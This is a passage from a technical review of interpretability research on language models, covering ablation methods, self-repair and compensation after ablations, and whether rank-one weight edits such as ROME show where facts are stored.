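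In five models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 across the phenomena. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

In the five models, the mean was within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so inserting the mean was almost the same as inserting zero. In GPT-2 XL, the mean was often clearly different from zero.

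The high correlations are weak evidence that the choice between zero and mean ablation rarely matters. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe averaging over all entries in all layers, which lets positive and negative values cancel. Both methods would therefore set an entry that normally stays near 3 to roughly zero. Replacing each entry with its own average, which is closer to the usual form of mean ablation, could produce larger differences. They also ablated entries of the residual stream, not the outputs of attention or feed-forward layers, so the correlations may not hold for those outputs.

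The low correlation matters more here because so much of the evidence about recall comes from GPT-2. A zero ablation in GPT-2 XL needs to be repeated with a second replacement value to check the result.

The results for the random controls also changed. With zero ablation, accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points for the selected entries and 1.68 for random ones. With mean ablation, it fell by 7.88 and 5.82 points. The gap shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06 because ablating random entries did more damage. The five models with near-identical replacements can hardly account for this, so it probably comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

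When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed 5% of the entries, accuracy fell by 15.17 points if the entries were selected and by 12.72 if they were random. With ablations that large, a big drop in accuracy is little evidence of what the particular components removed do.

### Removing the wrong thing

A coding error can also make a result wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found one while checking an existing program for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small.

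An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector z and multiplies it by the output matrix:

attention output = W_O z

Each head has its own section of z, but multiplying by W_O mixes the sections. Removing a head therefore requires setting its section of z to zero before the multiplication. The program instead set a section of the same size to zero in the result.

Removing an attention head is different from zeroing one entry of the layer's output. If two heads output 2 and 5, and W_O produces their sum and difference, the layer writes (7, −3). Without the first head, it would write (5, −5). Zeroing the first entry of the layer's output instead gives (0, −3), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

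Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on a task in which GPT-2 small sees four words and must complete the list when it is repeated. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model.

This error affects any claim about which heads inside an attention layer hold or move a fact. It doesn't affect experiments that zero the whole layer, like those of Choe and colleagues, because they are meant to remove every head's output.

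### When accuracy hides an effect

Huang also shows how accuracy can miss damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right but none of the addition problems used for comparison, so its accuracy on addition couldn't fall. On the copying task, a head could become much less helpful without changing the top answer.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Even the intact model gave the right answer an average probability of only about 0.44, so it was much less certain than its accuracy of nearly 100% suggested.

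Studies of recall usually test only facts that the model already gets right. Accuracy is therefore 100% before any intervention, so a layer that supports the answer without being essential can look irrelevant.

### Controls that change the verdict

To avoid choosing heads by luck, Huang picked the five on half of the copying examples and measured their effect on the other half, where it was 0.412. The average effect was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five, so these heads clearly matter for the task.

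The five heads may not matter especially for copying. Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying and compared the difference with that of randomly chosen heads. About 8% of the random draws showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run planned in advance, with 500 examples, this rose to 27% (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage is likely to affect many tasks. In DistilGPT2, however, the chosen heads passed the test for specificity.

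The way researchers select components can also favour one kind of layer. Under one of Li and Subramani's two scoring methods, feed-forward layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the selected components in the two Gemma 2 models. Both methods selected feed-forward layers far out of proportion to their number, so random controls matched by type, like the ones Li and Subramani used, matter for any ranking that mixes the two kinds.

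### Checks for a claim about a layer type

These results suggest five checks for a claim that attention or feed-forward layers carry a function.

1. The code should remove only the intended component. Huang's tests confirm this on a small model by checking that the ablation leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged and that undoing it restores the original result.
2. The effect should hold under more than one replacement and measure. For recall, this means swapped subjects as well as noise, means as well as zeros, single layers as well as windows, and logit differences or log-probabilities as well as accuracy.
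3. The damage should exceed that from random components of the same kind, number and depth, on examples that played no part in the selection. It should also exceed the damage to a task that doesn't need the function.
4. A comparison between model families should use facts that the models know with similar confidence, or at least report effects relative to the gap that the corruption caused.
5. A claim about storage needs evidence that the layer can supply the fact when the other kind of layer can't. Restoring Qwen's early attention with its feed-forward layers severed would be such a test.

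## How the rest of the network compensates for an ablation

When removing a layer barely lowers the right answer's score, the layer may have done little, or it may have done a lot and later components changed their outputs to compensate. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In the models studied so far, attention and feed-forward layers take part in self-repair differently, which complicates any comparison between them.

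### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. When they ablated the three name mover heads, which normally copy "Mary" to the output, backup heads that had contributed little began to copy the name in their place.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well these backup heads work. In the intact model, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, changed that lead by only 0.28, about 11%. Removing the name movers and eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

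Ablating one component at a time therefore understates both groups. The name movers look unimportant because the backups replace them, and the backups look unimportant because they do little while the name movers work. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be identical for a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head. Their method instead measures the effect of removing each head twice:

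growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

When heads were ranked by growth, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the ablation disrupts the model. To use this method, a researcher must already know which heads to remove.

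### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in whole layers during factual recall. They used a 32-block model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. At the last position, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They compared two effects:

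direct effect = score with the layer replaced and all other layers held at their clean outputs − clean score

total effect = score with the layer replaced and the later layers recomputed − clean score

Here the effects come from changing one layer's output, although the earlier account of mediation analysis used the same names for the effects of corrupting a prompt. A researcher can find the direct effect with almost no extra computation by reading off the layer's own term in the final scores and subtracting it.

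An ablation removes this term and may also break later layers that rely on it, so one would expect the total loss to be at least as large as the direct loss. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. The difference between the two is the compensation:

compensation = total effect − direct effect

McGrath and colleagues recalculated every later layer's direct contribution after each ablation to find where the compensation came from. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

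In the intact model, many of the late feed-forward layers lower the leading token's logit, which the researchers call erasure. When an attention layer that promoted the token was removed, these feed-forward layers lowered the logit less. Together, the weaker erasure and the stronger contributions from the remaining attention layers restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the two effects were largest.

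After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for much of the response, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from reduced erasure. At that layer, the size of the direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The earliest layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer through later layers, so comparing the two effects can't show how much of their contribution the network replaces.

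Stronger attention and weaker erasure can produce the same measurements even though they mean different things. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 points to the right answer and one later component responds to its removal.

| | Later component, intact | Score, intact | Later component, after ablation | Score, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Erasure | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

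In both rows, the direct effect is −2, the total effect is −0.6 and the compensation is 1.4. With a backup, the ablated layer supplied the whole score, so the small drop understates its contribution. With erasure, the small drop accurately measures the layer's net contribution, because the later component was already cancelling most of what the layer wrote. Only the later component's output in the intact run distinguishes the two cases.

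It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was the cause. Self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, although it could still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor robustness, but they did not test this.

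### Normalization and erasing neurons

Some self-repair happens without any layer responding. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

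In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last block showed self-repair. The two layers of a Pythia block run in parallel, so no attention or feed-forward layer comes after these heads. The only remaining step that could respond is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Call this factor S before the ablation and S′ after it. For a head with nothing but normalization after it,

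change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the normalization factor falls from S to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.3 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution appears to have been restored, even though no other component has taken over its job.

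The choice of replacement matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor shrank in about 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. Across many layers, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after the researchers had capped the share for each token at 0 and 100%. They treat the figure as a rough guide. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

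Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual feed-forward neurons. In Llama-7B, they ablated a late attention head on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. In more than 40% of cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of that effect. Many of these neurons had been lowering the right token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so a few strong ones are only part of the response.

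The amount of self-repair varied just as much, even for a single head. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. The researchers concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

They did suggest a more general reason to expect it. The residual stream may act as a guess whose error each layer reduces, so a later head copies "Mary" only if no earlier head has done so. They supported this by finding that GPT-2 small's backup heads start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups also copy names in other texts without any ablation. But induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups, so the idea can't apply to every task.

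### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. Earlier studies compared models with and without a given component. That comparison can't show whether later components switch on after the loss or respond gradually to the strength of the signal, as they would also do in the intact model. The researchers therefore varied the signal in steps.

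They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model they found one or two feed-forward neurons, the core, that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activity a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, replacing its activity with a value v gives a dose of

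dose = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′) / 2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement. Suppose the activity is 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. For the true statement, the midpoint m is 1 and the difference Δ is −1 − 3 = −4, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2(1 − 0) / (−4) = −0.5.

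| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 1 | 1 |
| The average, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation overshoots the neutral point on the true statement and stops short of it on the false one. Resample ablation gives a dose of 1 or −1 here, depending on which statement supplies the value. Researchers who use any of these methods without checking m and Δ don't know how much of the signal they removed.

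The next step was to measure how much a later unit supports the right verdict at each dose. A unit here is a neuron or a single direction in a layer's output. With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues swapped the unit's activity for its activity on the partner statement and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. They fitted the results with a straight line:

E(dose) = own + γ × dose

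Here E is the unit's contribution, own is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the unit's sensitivity to the core's signal. The researchers call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. One counterweight in the last block of Qwen2.5-7B has own = −1.78 and γ = −1.16 on true statements, so the line gives a contribution of −2.94 at a dose of 1 and −1.78 at a dose of 0. If a researcher replaces the core's activity with the average, this neuron appears to compensate by adding 1.16 logits. According to the dose account, it had been subtracting those 1.16 logits in response to the core's signal and stopped when the signal disappeared.

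The researchers counted 68 of the 81 later units that the core could influence as following the law, and 52 of these 68 were counterweights. The criterion was lenient, because a unit qualified if its slope differed reliably from zero, even if its response was not straight. They tested straightness separately, using doses of 0.5 and −0.5 that they had left out of the fit. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model, but a curve through the original points predicted the new ones better, as did joining neighbouring measurements. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear, which is evidence against a sudden switch in these units.

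The account also holds for most of the GPT-2 small heads on which it could be tested. The researchers varied the signal in two name movers and measured the ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup heads. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the backup heads' slopes ranged from −0.02 to −0.13.

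This is easier to reconcile with dormant backups than the two papers' language suggests. A head with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and one point at a dose of 0. It would seem inactive in the intact model and become active after an ablation, even though its contribution follows the same straight line throughout. A counterweight opposes the core's signal before the ablation, but it can still support the right answer. One unit in Mistral-7B has own = 0.30 and γ = −0.08, so it supports the verdict in the intact model and supports it slightly more when the core weakens.

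Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the units the researchers checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a neuron's activity with its partner's value doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way deleting a head does.

The evidence comes from the GPT-2 test and one true-or-false task in which the answer was read at a single token. The researchers chose units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the rest of the network. The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. Ordinary ablations can fall outside that range. Mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction, because the formula divides by the difference in core activity between two statements, and for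 some pairs that difference was close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component would be a real exception if it had no sensitivity to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. Their results don't rule out such components elsewhere.

### Removing a head and a feed-forward layer together

Self-repair is one reason why the effects of separate ablations don't add up. The discrepancy is the interaction:

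interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the head − effect of removing the feed-forward layer

In the earlier two-layer example, zeroing attention causes a drop of 6 points and zeroing the feed-forward layer causes a drop of 4. Zeroing both causes a drop of only 6, which is 4 less than the sum of the separate drops, so the interaction is −4. It is negative because most of attention's effect passes through the feed-forward layer. The interaction is positive when components back each other up, as in GPT-2 small.

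Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. For three of the pairs, the components that mattered included both an attention head and a feed-forward layer. The effect of removing one of each together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects' combined size. It was larger than the sum in two cases and smaller in the third. Each figure comes from one pair of prompts and one arbitrarily chosen pair of components, so the results show only that the interaction can be considerable.

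Within a block that runs attention first, the order of the layers partly explains why the joint effect of removing a head and the feed-forward layer differs from the sum of their separate effects. Removing the head changes the feed-forward layer's input, and therefore how much is lost when that layer is removed too, but removing the feed-forward layer can't change the head's output. However, all three Qwen pairs spanned different blocks, and Khemais found no rule that predicts whether the joint effect across blocks will be larger or smaller than the sum. In five small transformers trained on an artificial task, the interactions within and between blocks often partly cancelled each other. The interaction between blocks had a median size of 0.59 logits, about twice the median of the total interaction.

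Interactions are much larger when researchers remove whole groups of layers. In Ryu and colleagues' trivia experiment, zeroing the attention and feed-forward layers together gave a factual score about 5 lower than the sum of their separate scores. The attention layers' measured contribution depends on the order of removal, because they score 3.859 if removed first and −1.151 if removed after the feed-forward layers.

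### Comparing attention with feed-forward layers

Compensation can make a layer look less important than one that directly contributes less. If an attention layer directly adds 2 points and the network restores 70% of the loss, removing the layer lowers the total by 0.6 points. Removing a feed-forward layer that adds 1 point lowers the total by 1 point if the network doesn't compensate. Researchers can't correct for this by scaling up every attention result, because the 70% is an average for the middle layers of one model. The figure also comes from attention ablations, and the network may compensate by a different amount for feed-forward ablations.

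Erasure also makes totals hard to interpret, because early feed-forward layers help build up the subject's representation while many late ones lower the score of the leading answer. Zeroing all of them, or adding up their contributions, mixes the two functions. A small net effect for feed-forward layers at the last position could come from several large effects that cancel.

Compensation is less likely to distort the comparison at the last subject token, where Geva and colleagues found that zeroing early feed-forward layers removes far more subject attributes than zeroing attention. That comparison concerns an earlier step than the ones where compensation has been measured. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers at the last position, where the model produces its answer, and the other studies also measured compensation in the final scores. But nobody has shown that the earlier step is unaffected.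 Other layers might partly replace either kind of layer there too, since Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have an alternative path through the blocks.

To call a layer idle, a researcher would need to show that its direct effect is small, that its total effect is also small when later layers are recomputed, and that its importance doesn't grow when likely substitutes are missing. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair usually interferes less with identifying which components matter than with measuring how much they matter. A few components have effects large enough to stand out even after partial repair. Claims that one kind of layer matters two or three times as much as the other depend on exact effect sizes, which self-repair distorts.

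## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was stored

A successful weight edit may not show where a fact was stored. Editing seems to give more direct evidence of storage than ablation, which measures what a model loses without a layer and can miss part of the loss because of self-repair. If changing one feed-forward matrix makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the matrix seems to have held "Seattle". Meng and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion in 2022, but later experiments found that edits also succeed in layers where tracing gives little sign of the fact.

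### How rank-one editing works

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a feed-forward layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. In GPT-2 XL they edit layer 18, near the centre of the band of layers they had identified by causal tracing. An edit has three steps.

1. Choose the key, k. The model reads the subject's name after several short random texts, and k is the average pattern of neuron activity in the chosen layer at the last subject token. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the words before the name.
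2. Choose the value, v. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays a building. No weights change at this stage.
3. Change W so that it returns v for k and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

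The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in memory. Those keys are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 activity patterns recorded on Wikipedia text, up to a constant factor that cancels out. The method is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

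The derivation assumes that W is already the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where V holds the values. Requiring W′k = v adds a Lagrange multiplier L to this condition, giving W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, which rearranges to the update. Substituting the update into W′k = v gives L.

Take W and C as the 2×2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old output for k is (1, 0), so L = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

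W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends k to v, as intended, and leaves (0, 1) alone because that key is perpendicular to k. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, and its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). In a language model, this could be another landmark whose neuron activity resembles the Space Needle's, and the edit would alter facts about that landmark too.

C reduces the edit's damage to directions that are common in ordinary text. When k = (1, 1) and C is the identity, the outputs for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change by half as much as the output for k. If the first neuron is usually more active, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the fractions become 0.2 and 0.8.

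This procedure does not use the location of the old fact. Gradient descent optimizes v only for its effect on the model's output, and the formula can install v in any feed-forward layer whose keys distinguish the subject from others. Success on the edited prompt is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Testing reworded prompts and other subjects, and comparing layers, are more informative.

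### Results on zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The edits raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%, while its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. Testing unrelated facts can miss damage, though, because an edit to a fact about the Space Needle is more likely to damage facts about other buildings in Seattle than unrelated ones.

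They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. Each comes with reworded prompts and with prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is correct. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and a similar subject counts as undisturbed if its correct answer remains more probable than the new one. They ran 7,500 of these edits on GPT-2 XL.

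| Method | Edited prompt: new answer preferred | Reworded prompts: new answer preferred | Similar subjects: correct answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one feed-forward layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

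Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects, and fine-tuning with limited weight changes failed on reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems, including in GPT-J. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

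The edits had limits that a change to a person's beliefs would not have. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

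Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they applied to reworded prompts most often when made around layer 18, close to where tracing effects peaked. The researchers took this to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

This is better evidence than success at one layer because it compares locations. But it compares averages, and two curves can both peak in the middle of a network for different reasons. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, each fact should be easiest to edit at the layer where its own traced effect is largest, whether that is layer 10 or layer 25, and averages can't show whether this is true.

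### Editing attention instead

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues compared ROME with an edit to attention. They fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where attention's late effect in tracing was centred, limiting how far each weight could move. After either edit, the model completed the original prompt by putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When the prompt began "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with edited attention called it a symbol of France, while the model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers recall the fact and late attention only helps to choose the next words.

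The two edits differ in more than the kind of layer. ROME edits layer 18 with a key averaged over contexts and a value optimized for the new fact, while the attention edit uses limited fine-tuning in a much later layer. Limited fine-tuning also generalized badly when Meng and colleagues applied it to a feed-forward layer, where the new answer was more probable than the original on only 48.7% of reworded prompts. The attention edit may therefore have failed because of the editing method. That edit also left the heads' output matrices unchanged, although these help determine what a head adds to the residual stream.

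Later editing methods have also targeted attention. Liu and colleagues found that attention's tracing effect in Qwen2.5-7B peaks within the first five layers, and they use tracing to choose separately which attention layers and which feed-forward layers to edit. Their method assumes that the layers that matter most for recall are the best ones to edit, as does the advice in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* to edit attention in Qwen models. Earlier work had already cast doubt on that assumption.

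### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned when they restored five adjacent feed-forward layers. They then applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and calculated

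rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

For many facts, tracing effects peaked outside the early-to-middle layers that editors usually choose, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet the average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, and 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

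Hase and colleagues also used regression to see what predicts an edit's success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect explained only 0.1% more.

An edit at the subject's position in the last block should fail for any fact, because no later attention layer can carry the new output to the end of the prompt. Since the other layers all scored above 96%, most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at that one layer. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict.

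Other results from the study make saturation unlikely to explain the whole finding. Scores on reworded prompts were much less saturated, and for these the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For the 74 facts whose location should be clearest, because their tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added 0.2 points to the prediction of rewrite scores. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing feed-forward outputs instead of restoring them.

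### Five versions of the editing task

Tracing and editing results might disagree because the two methods involve different tasks. Tracing restores a correct answer after noise has hidden the subject, while ROME replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on a normal prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more versions of the editing task and tried each with ROME, the mass-editing method MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. They illustrate the tasks with the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

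| Version | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 points |
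| Fact Forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same kind of input and the same aim as tracing, and a small link between tracing results and editing success reappeared when it was used. The aim of producing the right answer can't explain this, because Fact Amplification has the same aim and showed a weaker link. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input. This makes sense, because with a noisy input an edit must supply information about the subject that the rest of the network lacks, as a restoration does. On a normal prompt, the edit instead has to outweigh information that is already there.

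Even in Fact Forcing, the link was clear only for fine-tuning. With ROME, tracing added 0.3 points. Always editing an early-to-middle feed-forward layer would still work better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

In Fact Erasure, the edit only had to lower the probability of "Spain", and it could do so by adding a vector that suppresses the word, without changing the weights that produce it. Location might have been expected to matter most in this task, since deleting something seems to require knowing where it is.

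### Overriding an answer without replacing it

If layer 5 adds 4 points to the score of "Seattle" and an edit makes layer 20 add 6 points to the score of "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though the weights that produce "Seattle" are unchanged. Rewriting layer 5 to support "Paris" would give the same answer. Testing the model's output can't distinguish these cases, so a successful edit shows that the edited layer can override an answer, not that it stored the old fact.

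If something later weakened the edit, the old answer could return after an override, but not after a true replacement, which would have erased it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studies edited models that still produce the old answer, a problem it calls superficial editing. It read the vectors at the last position as predictions and found that feed-forward layers consistently lowered the old answer's probability, while certain attention layers late in the network raised it. Some of the old information therefore seems to survive the edit. These attention layers may store it, or they may extract it from vectors that the edit did not change.

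Hase and colleagues explain their result similarly. They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that one strong edit before or after those layers can outweigh it. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of these layers doesn't show which layer held the fact before. With MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues divide each new fact about equally among layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. After 10,000 simultaneous zsRE edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, but that is little reason to infer that training had divided each fact equally among those six layers.

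That an edit can work at so many depths is still surprising, since later layers should depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. The evidence for this dependence is less settled than either paper suggests. Both cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao, Pascual and Wattenhofer, but Meng and colleagues cite it as showing that changing the order of layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite it as showing that arbitrary swaps greatly damage a model.

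None of this refutes causal tracing. Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the model's vectors carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where an editor should intervene. They accept that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than elsewhere, as tracing would suggest, but note that nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts.

### Why edits might work away from the fact

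In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that replace only part of a vector. They found that such a patch can change the output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model does not normally use.

Editing a vector can change a model's answer even when none of the numbers in it plays any part in the model's usual choice. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for Seattle and −1 for Paris, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, and they would favour "Seattle" if it were positive, but it is always 0 on ordinary prompts. A researcher takes the Paris vector (−1, 0) and replaces only its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of the Seattle vector (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the answer changes.

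Makelov and colleagues show that this effect is connected to rank-one editing, and offer it as an explanation for why an edit's success does not indicate where the fact is stored. An edit could likewise send "Paris" along a route the model never used for "Seattle". They conclude that researchers need further evidence before trusting such a patch, not that such patches are useless.

Hochman and colleagues (2026), who found that recall usually takes several blocks, suggest that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at a stage that the subject's representation has to pass through, whether or not the model stores the fact there. If they are right, edits should work better in the blocks on a fact's path than in those the path skips, which can be tested.

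Existing results fit this prediction only in part. In the two models that Hochman and colleagues tested, the main path ended by about block 8 on average, but ROME also worked at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J. GPT-J may differ from those models, but another experiment by Hochman and colleagues suggests why late edits can succeed. After the main path was complete, they replaced the name's vectors in all higher blocks with those of another person. Both models then failed to give the right answer for more than 99% of main paths. So the answer still depends on the vectors at the subject's position after the model has retrieved the fact, and an edit there could change the answer without being part of the retrieval.

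### Edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where editing seemed to clearly confirm a location, though for truthfulness rather than factual recall. Earlier work had used classifiers to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, a difference far too large to be chance.

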